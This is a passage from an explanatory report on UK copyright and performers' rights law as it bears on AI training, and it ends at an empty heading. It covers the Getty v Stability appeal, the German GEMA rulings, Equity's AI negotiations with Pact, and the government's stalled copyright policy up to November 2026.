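On 16 December 2025 the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Smith said reasonable lawyers may disagree about it, and that no court had considered it before in relation to an AI model. She refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks.

The case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the appeal in the week Getty was due to present its arguments. Smith's interpretation remains the best guide to how UK law treats model weights unless the appeal judges overturn it.

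Because the appeal concerns secondary infringement, a win for Getty wouldn't establish that training itself is unlawful. It could still have a large effect, because developers that distribute their model weights in the UK might become liable for copying they did abroad. Getty has also refiled its American case against Stability in California, according to Mills & Reeve's *Getty Images v Stability AI arguments on infringement of copyright* (2025). A US court could examine the training directly.

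### The Munich rulings

A week after Smith's judgment, the Munich regional court reached a different result in GEMA v OpenAI. GEMA, the German music-rights society, based its case on the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The judges held that the memorised lyrics in the model's weights were copies under German copyright law, even though the words were stored as numerical values spread across the model.

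German law has a text and data mining exception that covers commercial use. The judges accepted that it could apply to copies made to analyse a work, but thought keeping the lyrics in the finished model went beyond analysis. They also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers and rejected its argument that users were to blame. Mills & Reeve report that OpenAI said it intended to appeal.

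Much of the difference between the London and Munich rulings comes from the evidence. GEMA could show that a model reproduced the lyrics of particular songs, whereas Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's pictures. A British judge could follow Smith's reasoning and still find that a model with memorised lyrics is an infringing copy.

The same German court went further in 2026, in a case between GEMA and the song generator Suno. *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the National Union of Journalists newsletter the Freelance, reports that the judges compared a model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, which also lose some detail but still count as copies. The article says the decision "directly contradicted" the Getty ruling. That is a little too strong, again because Getty never argued that its pictures were in the model.

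On training, the court found that Suno had infringed copyright by copying songs in the United States. The judges first held that German law on collecting societies entitled GEMA to a judgment in Germany. They then applied American law to the copying, spent 30 pages on fair use, and decided that Suno had no lawful access to the songs because it had bypassed YouTube's restrictions on downloading.

A British copyright owner might try something similar, given the Supreme Court's decision on the Stormtrooper helmets. The owner would first have to persuade an English court that the court had jurisdiction over the developer, which is much easier with a company based in England, such as Stability, than with one based in California. German decisions don't bind British judges but may have some influence on them, because both countries' copyright rules draw on the same EU directives.

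### One television drama, four situations

Suppose a developer copies every episode of a British television drama, without a licence, to train a video generator it plans to sell.

If an AI company makes the copies in London, it very probably infringes copyright in the recordings, the script and the music. It has copied entire works, and neither the exception for temporary copies nor the one for non-commercial research applies. Some doubt remains, mainly because no British judge has yet decided such a case. The producer would also need to prove that it owns the rights. Getty failed to do this for two photographs of a cricket ground because it couldn't establish which of its companies had employed the photographer.

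If a developer does all the copying and training in California, and people in Britain use the generator through a website, the copying almost certainly doesn't infringe UK copyright. Whether it infringes American copyright is unsettled. Two federal judges in California sided with AI companies on training in 2025, for conflicting reasons. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects 'fair use' defense over AI training* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal appeals court found that another company's copying to build its training data was not fair use. That ruling came in a dispute with Thomson Reuters in a different part of the country, so it doesn't bind judges in California.

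Offering the website to British users probably doesn't infringe UK copyright either, as long as the generator doesn't reproduce the drama. The weights stay on a server abroad and nobody imports them. Getty accepted this about Stability's own website, and the High Court held that such a remote service could never amount to secondary infringement. Even a complete win for Getty on appeal might therefore not affect the most common way of using AI.

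The answer could change if the developer publishes its weights and people download them in the UK. Smith held that such downloads count as importing, and thought there might have been millions of them in Stability's case. But under her judgment, importing the weights infringes copyright only if the model has at some point contained a copy of the drama. This is the least certain of the four answers, because it depends on both the appeal and what the model has memorised. If the weights contain recognisable episodes, the producer has a good case even under Smith's interpretation.

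Finally, a user in Manchester asks the generator for a clip and gets a scene from the drama, with the same dialogue and action. This probably infringes copyright, even if the developer trained the generator abroad, because the user's device makes a new copy in the UK. A different scene with a similar mood or premise would not infringe.

The claim may be easier to win over the script than over the footage. In Norowzian v Arks, a dispute over a Guinness advertisement, the High Court held in 1998 that a newly shot imitation of a film doesn't copy the recording. A developer might argue that its generator also made new images of an old scene, but that argument won't help much if the clip repeats the script.

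British judges also haven't decided how to divide liability between the user who asked for the clip and the developer whose system produced it. In the EU, an adviser to the highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives infringing answers, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion doesn't bind even the EU's own judges, but together with the Munich rulings it suggests that developers can't count on blaming their users.

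### Is it theft?

Copying a work to train AI is not theft in English criminal law. The Theft Act 1968 defines theft as dishonestly appropriating property belonging to someone else with the intention of permanently depriving them of it. The Act covers intangible property, including copyright, but a developer who copies a drama does not deprive the producer of the drama or the copyright.

The Court of Appeal dealt with a very similar point in 1985, in R v Lloyd. A cinema projectionist had been smuggling out films for a few hours at a time so that his associates could make pirate copies, then returning them before anyone noticed. The court quashed the men's convictions for conspiracy to steal because they had never meant to keep the films, which could still be shown to paying audiences. By the same reasoning, downloading a digital copy of a film isn't theft of the film.

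Copyright infringement is usually a civil matter, and the owner can sue for compensation, a share of the infringer's profits or an order to stop. Some infringement is also a crime. A person who makes infringing copies for sale, knowing or having reason to believe that they are infringing, faces up to ten years in prison, compared with a maximum of seven for theft.

Those offences mostly target people who trade in pirated goods. A developer that copies films for its own use isn't making the copies for sale. It might commit a lesser offence by keeping pirated films in the course of business in order to copy them again, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the company knew, or had reason to believe, that the films were infringing copies. This would be easier to prove with films from a notorious pirate site than with clips from an ordinary web page.

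However, the actors were writing an open letter, not an indictment, and people often use "theft" for wrongs that the Theft Act doesn't cover. A comedian whose rival performs her jokes will say that he stole them. Copyright owners make their living by charging for permission. A company that takes the work without asking deprives them of a fee and of the chance to refuse, even though they keep the work itself. If the company then sells a product that competes with them, they may lose future income as well. The actors' complaint is quite close to a well-known remark by the senior judge Lord Bingham, quoted by Smith, that nobody else may for a time "reap what the copyright owner has sown".

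People who dislike the word say it assumes what the actors need to prove. Nobody owes a fee for learning from a film, and developers say that training is a kind of learning. This argument defends what a model learns better than it defends how the developer got the film. A student has normally paid to see the film or watched it with the owner's permission, and doesn't need to keep a copy of the entire archive.

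Morally, "theft" is a fair if heated word for a company that knowingly takes pirated work and builds a business on it. It fits less well where a developer collected pages that anyone could read, in a country whose law may allow this. The moral charge can apply to copying anywhere, but the signatories also say that the companies disregarded UK copyright law. That second charge holds only if copying happened in the UK, or if a model or output brings a copy into the country.

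## What rights do actors have in the performances used for training?

The copyright in a film normally belongs to a production company, not the actors. Actors start out with separate rights over recordings of their performances, and unlicensed copying of a film in the UK to train a model would probably infringe both the copyright and those rights. But actors often sign away the most useful of their rights before filming starts, so they may have no claim to bring even if a company took protected work.

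### Who owns a film

Under the 1988 Act, a film's authors are its producer and its principal director. The producer is whoever made the arrangements for the film, usually a company, and directors normally transfer their share of the copyright to it. Freelance screenwriters and composers own the script and music at first, then sell or license them to the same company. In British television, independent producers often keep the copyright in the dramas they make for the BBC or ITV and license the channel to show them. A broadcaster that makes a programme itself usually owns the recording.

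Acting doesn't give anyone a share of this copyright, although some actors have had one for other reasons. Kenneth Branagh, who signed the letter, wrote and directed *Belfast* (2021), so he was one of that film's authors, though his contracts may have transferred the copyright. An actor who improvises lines on camera may also be the author of those lines. But most of the "artistic works" the signatories say were taken belong to other people, including the companies that hire actors.

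### What the Act gives performers

Part II of the 1988 Act gives performers rights of their own. It covers acting, music, readings and variety acts that a person performs live. Acting in front of a film crew counts as live.

Nobody may record a performance, or broadcast it live, without the performer's consent. Performers can't sell this right. It is little use against AI companies, because an actor who performs a scene on set has agreed to the recording, but it is more useful against someone who films a play from the audience.

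For AI training, the important right is control over copying. Nobody may copy a recording of a performance, or of a substantial part of it, without the performer's consent. The Act covers transient copies and copies of copies, so a developer that downloads a film from a pirate site can't argue that somebody else made the first copy. Performers have similar rights over selling and renting out copies and over making a recording available on demand. These are property rights, so a performer can transfer them to someone else.

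The Act also guarantees some payments. Performers are entitled to a share when radio stations or shops play commercially released sound recordings. Actors who transfer the rental right in a film keep a right to reasonable payment for rentals, which a contract can't take away. The Act guarantees no equivalent payment for AI training. It also doesn't guarantee film actors a payment when a channel repeats the film, so they rely on their contracts for that.

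Since 2006, performers have also had the moral rights to ask for a credit and to object to distortions that damage their reputation. An audiobook narrator, for example, can object if a publisher distorts the recording. Neither right extends to films, so an actor whose filmed performance is distorted has to find another legal argument.

Performers' rights in a film generally last for 50 years from the end of the year of its release. The copyright usually lasts much longer, until 70 years after the last of the director, writers and composer dies. Judi Dench and Ian McKellen both acted on screen in the 1960s. A developer that copied their films from that decade today could easily infringe the copyright, but the actors' rights in those films have expired.

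### What actors sign away

In a typical screen contract, the actor consents to the filming and assigns the rights over copies to the producer, often in wording broad enough to cover media not yet invented. An actor can assign the rights in a performance before giving it, as long as the assignment is in writing and signed. Under other contracts, the actor keeps the rights and licenses the producer to use the recording in agreed ways.

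In return, the actor gets a fee, and often further payments if the producer sells the programme abroad or a channel keeps showing it. Equity negotiates minimum terms with Pact, the trade body for British film and television producers. Fleming, Equity's general secretary, told Screen Daily that these agreements cover 90% of film and television. The agreements also set the minimum terms for streaming services such as Netflix and Disney+.

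A company that owns footage doesn't always have the right to reuse the performances in it. After Peter Sellers died in 1980, film-makers made *Trail of the Pink Panther* from clips and unused scenes from his earlier films. Sellers's executors sued and won, because he had agreed to the use of those performances only in the original films. The courts were applying older legislation, and modern contracts tend to leave less room for such a claim. But an actor with a narrow contract could make a similar argument about AI training, since agreeing to appear in a drama isn't obviously agreeing to have the performance used to train a video generator.

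A producer is in a much stronger position if the actor has assigned it all their rights in the performance, because it then owns the right to copy the performance and doesn't need to show that anyone had AI in mind when the actor signed. Two actors in the same scene could easily have different rights, depending on their contracts.

### When training infringes performers' rights

If a developer in London downloads a television drama to train a video generator, it copies a recording of every actor's performance. Without consent from someone entitled to give it, the developer very probably infringes performers' rights as well as copyright. The Act repeats its copyright exceptions for temporary copies and non-commercial research in the part about performers, so they protect the developer no better against a performers' rights claim than against a copyright claim.

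Whoever owns the right over copies of a performance can sue. An actor who has kept that right can sue even if the producer doesn't want to. If the actor assigned it to the production company, the company can sue, and the contract determines whether the actor gets a share of the damages. John Enser made a similar point about deepfakes, Inquisitr reported, saying that the rights a deepfake infringes may belong to a studio and not to the actor.

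To have a claim, actors must also show that someone copied the footage or its soundtrack. They have no performers' rights in subtitles, because these contain no performance. A publicity photograph isn't a recording of a performance, because by "recording" the Act means a film or sound recording.

Actors are in an even weaker position than producers if the training happened in the United States. Neither UK copyright nor UK performers' rights cover copying there. A British producer can sue under American copyright law, but that law gives film actors no similar right in their performances. In *Garcia v. Google* (2015), a federal appeals court in California rejected an actress's claim to copyright in her five-second appearance in a film, even though the film-maker had deceived her about the film. Some American states have laws against the commercial use of a person's identity, but these would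 help more against a recognisable replica than against the copying of a film for training.

### Why an imitation can escape the Act

The Act defines a recording of a performance as a film or sound recording made from the live performance, from a broadcast of it, or "directly or indirectly" from another recording of it. An impressionist who copies Dench's voice makes a new performance, so a recording of the impressionist isn't a recording of Dench. Equity has argued since its *Stop AI Stealing the Show* campaign that AI can likewise imitate an actor without recording their performance, for example by generating a speech the actor never gave.

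Performers could rely on the word "indirectly", because the model learned the voice from recordings and its output arguably derives from them. But the new file must also be a recording of a performance the actor gave. That is hard to argue when the actor never made the speech, so Equity is probably right about wholly synthetic performances.

Many deepfakes contain real footage. Someone who changes only the mouth and the words in a real clip of an actor has copied the clip, and the Act covers that. It would also cover a generator that reproduced a recognisable stretch of an actor's performance from its training data. Even when a model generates something entirely new, the developer may have infringed performers' rights earlier by copying the recordings it trained on.

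In its 2023 campaign report, the union Equity proposed that Parliament reform performers' rights and moral rights, create an image right, and adopt the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which the UK had decided not to implement after Brexit. The directive entitles performers who license or transfer their rights to "appropriate and proportionate" payment, and generally to regular information about how companies use their work. Both would help an actor whose producer sold a back catalogue for training. A letter covered in The Stage's *Government urged to rethink catastrophic data mining exemption plans* had cited the campaign, arguing that existing law didn't let performers control the use of their image, voice and likeness. The letter also opposed a plan to let anyone mine creative work for any purpose.

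### Asking companies what they hold

Actors who have signed away their performers' rights still have rights over their personal data. A recording of an identifiable person's face or voice counts as personal data whoever owns the film. Under UK data protection law, people can send an organisation a subject access request, which requires it to say what data it holds about them, why, and who has received it. The organisation normally has a month to reply and can't charge for an ordinary request.

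In autumn 2025 Fleming announced that Equity would coordinate such requests from tens of thousands of actors to technology companies and producers. In Digital Watch's *UK actors’ union demands rights as AI uses performers’ likenesses without consent*, he says he wants to "make it so hard for tech companies and producers" that they agree to collective deals on rights.

This is a sensible way to look for evidence, since AI companies publish so little about their training data. It could also work where performers' rights don't, because UK data protection law can apply to a foreign company that offers services to people in Britain, even if its computers are in California. But organisations only have to make reasonable and proportionate searches, and a developer may say that it can't find one actor among millions of unlabelled clips. Organisations can also refuse requests that are plainly unfounded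 or excessive. A company might cite Fleming's stated aim to argue that the requests are a bargaining tactic, although an actor who sincerely wants to know what the company holds would have a good answer.

The law firm Lewis Silkin noted in 2023 that performers could try to use their right to have personal data erased. That right has exceptions, and deleting a clip from a developer's files doesn't undo the changes that training on it made to the model's weights. Equity's AI toolkit offered more practical help for future work, with sample contract clauses on performance cloning and a template letter asking for the removal of content.

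The dispute over Tilly Norwood, a synthetic "actress", shows how hard it is for actors to know whether an AI studio has used their likeness. Performers widely condemned Norwood's launch in September 2025. Briony Monroe, a Scottish actor, claims that the creators used her facial features and mannerisms. The AI studio behind the character denies it.

Resemblance alone wouldn't give Monroe a claim under the 1988 Act, because she doesn't own her features or mannerisms. If the studio copied recordings of her performances in the UK, she might have a claim, depending on her contracts. If it used photographs, the photographer would be more likely to have a copyright claim, and Monroe would have to rely mainly on data protection law. If it used nothing of hers, the likeness could be a coincidence. Only the studio's records could show which of these happened.

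### Equity's dispute with producers

In February 2025 Equity threatened legal action over AI training in a letter to the heads of the BBC, ITV, Disney and Pact. The letter also went to the audiobook company Audible and the video games trade body Ukie. According to Deadline's *UK Actors Union Threatens Court Action To BBC, ITV, Disney & Pact* (2025), Equity complained that content owners were licensing recordings to AI companies for training, "exploiting the content in new ways" that nobody had previously contemplated. It wanted informed consent, transparency and payment for past and future uses.

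In these cases the AI company may have got a licence and paid for it, as copyright owners ask. The actor's complaint is then against the producer, who may have sold something it didn't fully own. If the actor had kept the rights over copies, the AI company could still be infringing them, because a producer can't license rights it doesn't have. If the actor had assigned them, there may be no infringement of performers' rights, and "theft" is a poor description of what happened, however unfair the actor thinks the sale was.

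Equity did not object to all training, and it said it had held "productive conversations" with companies that hire its members specifically to create training material. It was more worried about existing recordings, and it had a new reason to worry because the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan had just proposed a training dataset of British media that was free of copyright problems. Permission from copyright owners alone wouldn't be enough for such a dataset if some performers had kept their own rights.

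The other part of the dispute concerned contracts for new productions. In June 2025, before a meeting with Pact, actors including Tamsin Greig and Alan Davies signed an open letter that called AI training "a red line". Televisual counted 1,472 signatures. The actors said they would not accept a deal without key protections for the use of their personal data to train AI systems. They also claimed that productions had digitally scanned thousands of performers without their informed consent.

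A digital scan is a detailed three-dimensional record of an actor's face or body, which effects artists can use to build a double. An actor who stands still in a ring of cameras probably isn't giving a dramatic performance, so the Act may not protect the scan. The actor would then have to rely mainly on the contract and data protection law. Olivia Williams suggested to The Guardian that productions should treat scans like nude scenes, using the data only for the scene it was collected for and deleting it once editing is finished. Some actors fear that companies will otherwise use the scans to train AI that takes their jobs.

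#### The vote on scanning

In December 2025 Equity asked its film and television members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set in order to win AI protections. InPublishing's *Equity announces indicative ballot results on AI protections for performers* reports that 99.6% said yes. Turnout was 75.1%. Screen Daily puts the number of eligible voters at 7,746 and IBC at 7,732. Either figure means that about 5,800 people voted and at most about two dozen voted no.

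The vote was indicative, so it tested opinion but didn't legally authorise industrial action. Members said they were prepared to refuse scans, but Equity would have needed a second, statutory ballot before organising a refusal. The turnout still gave the threat some weight, because the voters had recently worked under the Pact agreements.

Pact told Screen Daily that most productions don't scan their casts, and that effects-heavy productions had done so for years before generative AI and told actors when and why. It said it had offered terms like those in other countries, and it thought Equity was asking for protection against developments that nobody could yet predict. Digital Watch reports that Pact also complained about AI companies' lack of transparency over training data, but feared that firms without access to new AI tools would fall behind. According to Broadcast, Equity asked for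 stronger legal protection in evidence to MPs on the culture committee, while Pact worried about "rushed" legislation.

Pact improved its offer after the vote. BroadwayWorld's *Performers Offered Better AI Protections After Ballot* (2026) reports that Equity agreed in January 2026 to negotiate further while keeping the option of a statutory ballot.

On 4 June 2026, members of the American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, approved a new agreement with the Hollywood studios. Wiggin's *AI and the creative industries* reports that the agreement covers replicas made without a scan, requires consent before a replica dubs an actor into another language, and obliges producers to protect replicas from unauthorised use and copying. In a statement published by The Canary (2026), Equity treated these terms as a minimum and told Pact and the streaming services to match them.

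#### The 2026 Pact agreement

Equity and Pact reached an agreement in November 2026, shortly before the letter to Lisa Nandy. Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026) says that producers will need permission to use a replica on each project and can no longer obtain "blanket consent". They also can't use a replica during a strike if that use requires consent. EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026), which relies on The Guardian for these details, adds that producers will pay performers for using their replicas. Producers will have to restrict access to the replicas to people with a legitimate business need.

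The AI terms are part of a wider package that would raise minimum fees by about 24% over three years for films with budgets above £50 million, and by 9% for television. The agreement would cover 10 years of television use instead of 15, so performers should receive further payments sooner. In *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026), Fleming calls the AI provisions "the best" in the business.

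Equity also called them the first collective AI protections for performers in UK film and television, according to C21Media's *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers* (2026). Equity seems to have overlooked its own June 2026 agreement covering programmes made for the Welsh-language channel S4C. The Morning Star's *Equity agrees major new television deal* reports that producers under that agreement can't digitally recreate, reuse or exploit performances without prior informed consent. "Exploit" might be broad enough to include training, but that would depend on the detailed contract terms.

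Equity failed to secure a contractual safeguard on "digital replica deletion" in the Pact deal, Inquisitr reports, citing Deadline. The deal therefore doesn't include Williams's idea of deleting a scan after editing. If a replica is kept, it can leak, or someone may be tempted to reuse it.

The second gap is training. Equity told its members that the offer doesn't establish explicit protections for using performances to train AI, according to The Guardian's account in EconoTimes. Such protections were the "red line" of June 2025, yet the union recommended accepting the offer. It may have judged that payment and control over replicas were worth having now, and that it could pursue protections on training through Parliament or the courts.

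The omission doesn't give producers new permission to license performances for training. Actors keep any rights over copies that they haven't assigned, and data protection law still applies. But if an actor has assigned those rights, the deal doesn't explicitly require the producer to ask the actor before selling the performance as training data, or to share the money.

Nearly 8,000 members could vote on the offer. The ballot closed at noon on 30 November 2026, the day Equity released the letter accusing AI companies of theft. If members accepted, the agreement will run from January 2027 to the end of 2029.

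## Why has the UK not settled the dispute over AI training?

The dispute has lasted because each side has blocked the other's proposals. Creators and their allies in Parliament defeated two government plans to let companies train AI on copyright works without asking first, and the government defeated their attempt to make companies disclose which works they use. The UK's copyright rules on training therefore did not change between OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and the actors' letter of 30 November 2026.

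### The plan of 2022

In June 2022 the Conservative government announced a copyright exception that would have let anyone copy works for text and data mining for any purpose. A developer would have needed lawful access to the work, for example by subscribing to a news site, but the owner couldn't have opted out or charged extra for the mining. Musicians, publishers and a House of Lords committee attacked the plan, and in February 2023 the minister George Freeman told MPs that it wouldn't go ahead.

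The government then asked technology companies and the creative industries to agree on a voluntary code. They failed to agree, and ministers gave up on it in February 2024, five months before Labour won a general election.

### A consultation with a preferred answer

Labour also wanted to attract AI companies. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote for the new government, recommended that the UK's rules on text and data mining be at least as competitive as the EU's. The government's consultation on copyright and AI ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 and offered four options.

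| Option | What a company training a commercial model in the UK would need | Share of online responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No change | A licence, unless one of the existing narrow exceptions applies | 7% |
| 1. Stronger copyright | A licence in all cases | 88% |
| 2. Broad exception | No licence, and owners can't object | 0.5% |
| 3. Exception with opt-out | No licence unless the owner has objected, but more openness about training data | 3% |

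The shares come from a progress update that ministers published in December 2025, which covered only the responses sent through the consultation website. For its March 2026 report, the UK government also counted emailed preferences, and support for option 0 rose to 10%.

Ministers preferred option 3, which they saw as a compromise. Developers would get clear permission to train in Britain, and owners would get more information and a way to refuse. EU law already has a similar exception for commercial text and data mining. Developers there need lawful access to a work, and owners who want to exclude their online works must object in a form that software can read.

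An owner might object through robots.txt, a file on a website that lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. This works reasonably well for a newspaper whose articles appear mainly on its own site, but badly for a television drama, because the producer can't attach an objection to every clip that viewers have posted elsewhere. An objection made in 2026 also can't remove the drama from a model trained in 2024.

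Option 3 would also have let the producer that owns the copyright in a drama decide whether to object to AI training, and the producer might have preferred not to. The existing exception for non-commercial research covers performers' rights as well as copyright, so a new commercial exception would probably have done the same. An actor who had kept the right over copies of a performance could then have lost control over its use in training.

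Some AI developers and researchers disliked the plan for the opposite reason. They thought the opt-out would leave the country with stricter rules than others had, so it wouldn't persuade anyone to train models in the UK. The ministers' compromise therefore had little support on either side.

#### What the 11,520 responses show

The government received 11,520 responses, 10,110 through the website and 1,410 by email. Many people sent in or built on template letters and survey answers that campaigners had circulated, and officials recorded each one as a separate response. Most responses reflected the views of the creative industries, which had the most obvious reason to take part. The percentages therefore should not be read as an opinion poll.

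The 88% support for option 1 is also less radical than it looks, because many of these respondents were content with existing copyright law and wanted better enforcement, particularly a duty on AI companies to reveal their training data. Together with the supporters of option 0, they were mostly asking the government to keep the law and enforce it effectively. The actors similarly complained about "disregard for longstanding UK copyright laws", not the laws themselves.

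Creators were already calling the practice theft. On the last day of the consultation, more than 1,000 musicians released an album of recordings of empty studios and performance spaces. Its twelve track titles together read "The British government must not legalise music theft to benefit AI companies".

### The fight over the data bill

The dispute reached Parliament while the consultation was still open. The Data (Use and Access) Bill was mostly about other subjects, such as digital identity checks and sharing customer data. Beeban Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords who directed the second *Bridget Jones* film, saw a chance to include rules on AI in it.

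In January 2025 the Lords backed Kidron's amendments. These would have required companies that ran web crawlers or general-purpose AI models with links to the UK to comply with UK copyright law wherever they did their training. The companies would also have had to identify their crawlers and disclose the material they had used.

The first of these requirements dealt with the biggest weakness in creators' legal position, which is that UK copyright law doesn't normally apply to copying in a Californian data centre. It was also the more ambitious requirement, because countries generally regulate copying only on their own territory. An American company could have objected that Britain was trying to govern its lawful conduct in the US. Britain could still have set conditions for selling the finished model to British customers, but companies might then have withheld some models from the UK.

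MPs removed the amendments. In May Kidron proposed a narrower version focused on transparency. It would have required ministers to make regulations obliging AI companies to give copyright owners enough information to find out whether their works had been used to train a model. The Lords voted for it on 12 May by 272 to 125, and MPs rejected it two days later by 297 to 168.

A bill must normally pass both houses in the same form, so it goes back and forth between them until they agree. Ministers argued that they should finish considering the consultation before legislating, and that a bill about data was the wrong place for rules on AI and copyright. They also invoked the Commons' control over public spending, because a regulator would need funding. Kidron's supporters answered that copyright owners couldn't enforce their rights if they didn't know who had copied their work, and that companies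 would keep copying in the meantime.

More than 400 artists and organisations signed a letter to Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, in support of Kidron's transparency amendment. They included Ian McKellen, one of the best-known signatories of the 2026 letter, so he had already called for disclosure, which Equity left out of its demands. Elton John, who also signed the letter to Starmer, told the BBC that ministers would be committing "theft, thievery on a high scale" if they let AI companies use artists' work without paying. At that point creators were using the word "theft" about the government as well as the companies.

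The Lords, who are unelected, usually give way to the Commons in the end. They did so in June, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law on the 19th without Kidron's clauses. In return the government accepted some deadlines. Section 135 required it to publish an economic impact assessment of its options within nine months. Section 136 required a report by the same date on how copyright works are used to develop AI, covering access to data, transparency, technical tools, licensing and enforcement. Ministers had to explain what they proposed, but they didn't have to change the law.

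### The human rights letter

Paul McCartney, Elton John, Kate Bush, Mick Jagger and dozens of others wrote to Starmer in September 2025, shortly before Donald Trump's state visit to Britain. They accused the government of failing to defend creators' human rights, because it had blocked attempts to make AI companies reveal which works they had used.

They relied on three treaties. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises authors' moral and material interests in what they produce. The Berne Convention sets minimum standards of copyright protection. The European Convention on Human Rights entitles everyone to the peaceful enjoyment of their possessions, and people can rely on that right in British courts.

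This argument has some merit, because the European Court of Human Rights treats copyright as a possession. In *Balan v Moldova* (2008) it ruled in favour of a photographer whose picture of a castle the Moldovan government had printed on identity cards without permission. But in that case the state itself had used the picture, whereas McCartney and the others were complaining that the state hadn't passed a law to help them catch private companies. The court generally gives governments a lot of freedom over economic policy, so such a claim would be hard to win.

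The argument would be stronger against a new exception, because Parliament would be taking away control that owners already have, but the Convention lets states limit property rights in the general interest. The argument also wouldn't help an actor who had assigned all the rights in a performance to a producer, because the producer would own them.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has given more attention to other dangers. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, which it published in September 2026, focuses on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy when AI harms someone. But the committee found that the law on AI in general was "patchy and confused", with no single body coordinating regulation. It also thought developers had too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems.

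### What ministers decided in March 2026

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *AI, copyright and the creative industries* on 6 March 2026, shortly before the government reached its own conclusions. The committee rejected the idea that weaker copyright was the way to build a British AI industry. It wanted ministers to rule out a commercial text and data mining exception with an opt-out, support a licensing market, and require developers to be open about their training data. It also called for protection against unauthorised digital replicas.

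Ministers published their own report on 18 March, the last day the Act allowed. They said a broad exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward", but they didn't name another preferred option. They promised to gather more evidence, talk to both sides about other approaches, and watch what happened in the courts and other countries.

The Lords committee had asked the government to rule out the exception, but the government only dropped it as its preferred option. Ministers could return to the idea without breaking any promise in the March report.

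Their first reason was opposition to the plan. They accepted that most respondents had rejected it, that creators feared unpaid competition from models trained on their own work, and that there was no consensus on an alternative.

They also thought the evidence was too weak. They couldn't tell whether changing copyright law would bring much AI investment to the UK, or how much the country would gain from it. It was unclear how copyright affected businesses that use AI, especially as autonomous agents become more common. And they didn't know what a broad exception would do to the market for licences, because most training would probably happen in the countries with the most permissive rules anyway.

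The last reason was that those rules were in doubt. More than 70 copyright cases involving AI had reportedly begun in the United States, most of them about fair use. The EU was reviewing its new transparency rules, and its highest court was considering a case about the text and data mining exceptions. India had just consulted on a compulsory licence that would let developers use any lawfully accessed work for a fee, but it hadn't announced a decision. The UK government wanted to see how some of this turned out before choosing a policy.

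Ministers said they wouldn't change copyright law until they were confident that the change would both protect the creative industries and help AI boost the economy. Copyright owners would need fair rewards for their work, and developers would need access to high-quality material. These aims don't always conflict, since a good licence can serve both. But a government that needs confidence on every point before it acts can nearly always find a reason to delay.

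The report did contain one fairly definite proposal for changing copyright law. The government proposed to abolish the protection that the UK has given since 1988 to works a computer generates without a human author. This would affect what AI output companies can own, without changing what they can copy for training.

### From April to November 2026

The policy barely moved over the next eight months, although the government around it changed a good deal.

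Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* asked for a legal duty on developers to disclose the copyright works they use. It opened on 29 April and passed 10,000 signatures in August, which entitled it to a government response. On 27 August, ministers replied that they were considering the duty as part of a wider review of how creators can control their work online. They repeated that they wouldn't change copyright law unless they were confident the changes were "workable" and would support the creative industries, the AI sector and the wider economy.

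Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July, and Kanishka Narayan became the first AI minister at Cabinet level. The announcement left out intellectual property, as the World IP Review headline *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK's first Cabinet-level AI Minister* indicates, and the omission prompted calls for someone to represent the subject at the centre of government. In August Barbara Keeley, who chaired the Lords inquiry, appealed directly to Burnham in a Rolling Stone UK article, *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI* (Keeley, 2026).

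Narayan seems to have been focused on other issues. In a letter about AI regulation to the chair of the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) called the safety and security of the British people the government's "overriding priority" and wrote that the full range of possible interventions remained under consideration, but did not mention copyright.

The reorganisation also made it hard to tell who was in charge. Narayan worked from the Cabinet Office, but the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade had answered the petition about training data. Lisa Nandy's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport was responsible for the creative industries, and said only that it would work with other departments on AI and copyright.

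On 13 October, Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative MP who chairs the Commons committee that scrutinises Nandy's department, wrote to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, to ask which minister and department now led on AI and copyright. In the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she wrote that seven months after the March report, the government had "yet to set out what regulatory action it intends to take".

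Dinenage also asked in her letter about promised work that was still unfinished. A consultation on digital replicas had been due in the summer and hadn't started. She asked whether an interim report on labelling AI-generated content would still appear in the autumn, and when the government would publish its review of creators' control over their work. Murray had until 30 October to reply.

When the actors' letter came out a month later, Nandy's department said the replica consultation would begin before the end of the year, Inquisitr reports. Replicas are the subject of the actors' main demand. The department gave no comparable date for a decision on training.

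### The position when the actors wrote

As of 30 November 2026, a company still needed a licence to train a commercial model in the UK on copyright works, unless a narrow exception in the 1988 Act covered the copying. The Act still didn't apply to copying abroad, and developers had no general duty to disclose which works they had used.

The government had no preferred reform. It no longer favoured the opt-out exception but had not ruled it out, and it was still considering whether to require transparency about training. The courts could also change the practical position without new legislation, most obviously through Getty's appeal over when an imported model counts as an infringing copy.

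Judges decide whether past copying was lawful, and a new copyright exception would normally apply only to copying done after Parliament passed it. But the actors' accusation could affect how ministers present their choices. A new exception looks like a reward for lawbreaking if ministers accept that companies have been breaking the law on an industrial scale, but if they think the companies mostly copied works lawfully in other countries, they may see it as letting British firms do what American ones already can.

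The charge of theft could also help the campaign for disclosure. A minister who takes it seriously but can't tell which works a company copied has a good reason to require the company to disclose them.

The signatories made neither argument. They asked for new rights against digital replicas, which the government could grant in full without changing the rules on training. They addressed the letter to Nandy, a natural choice for performers, but Dinenage's question suggests that another minister may have had the final say on copyright.

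### Should the government wait?

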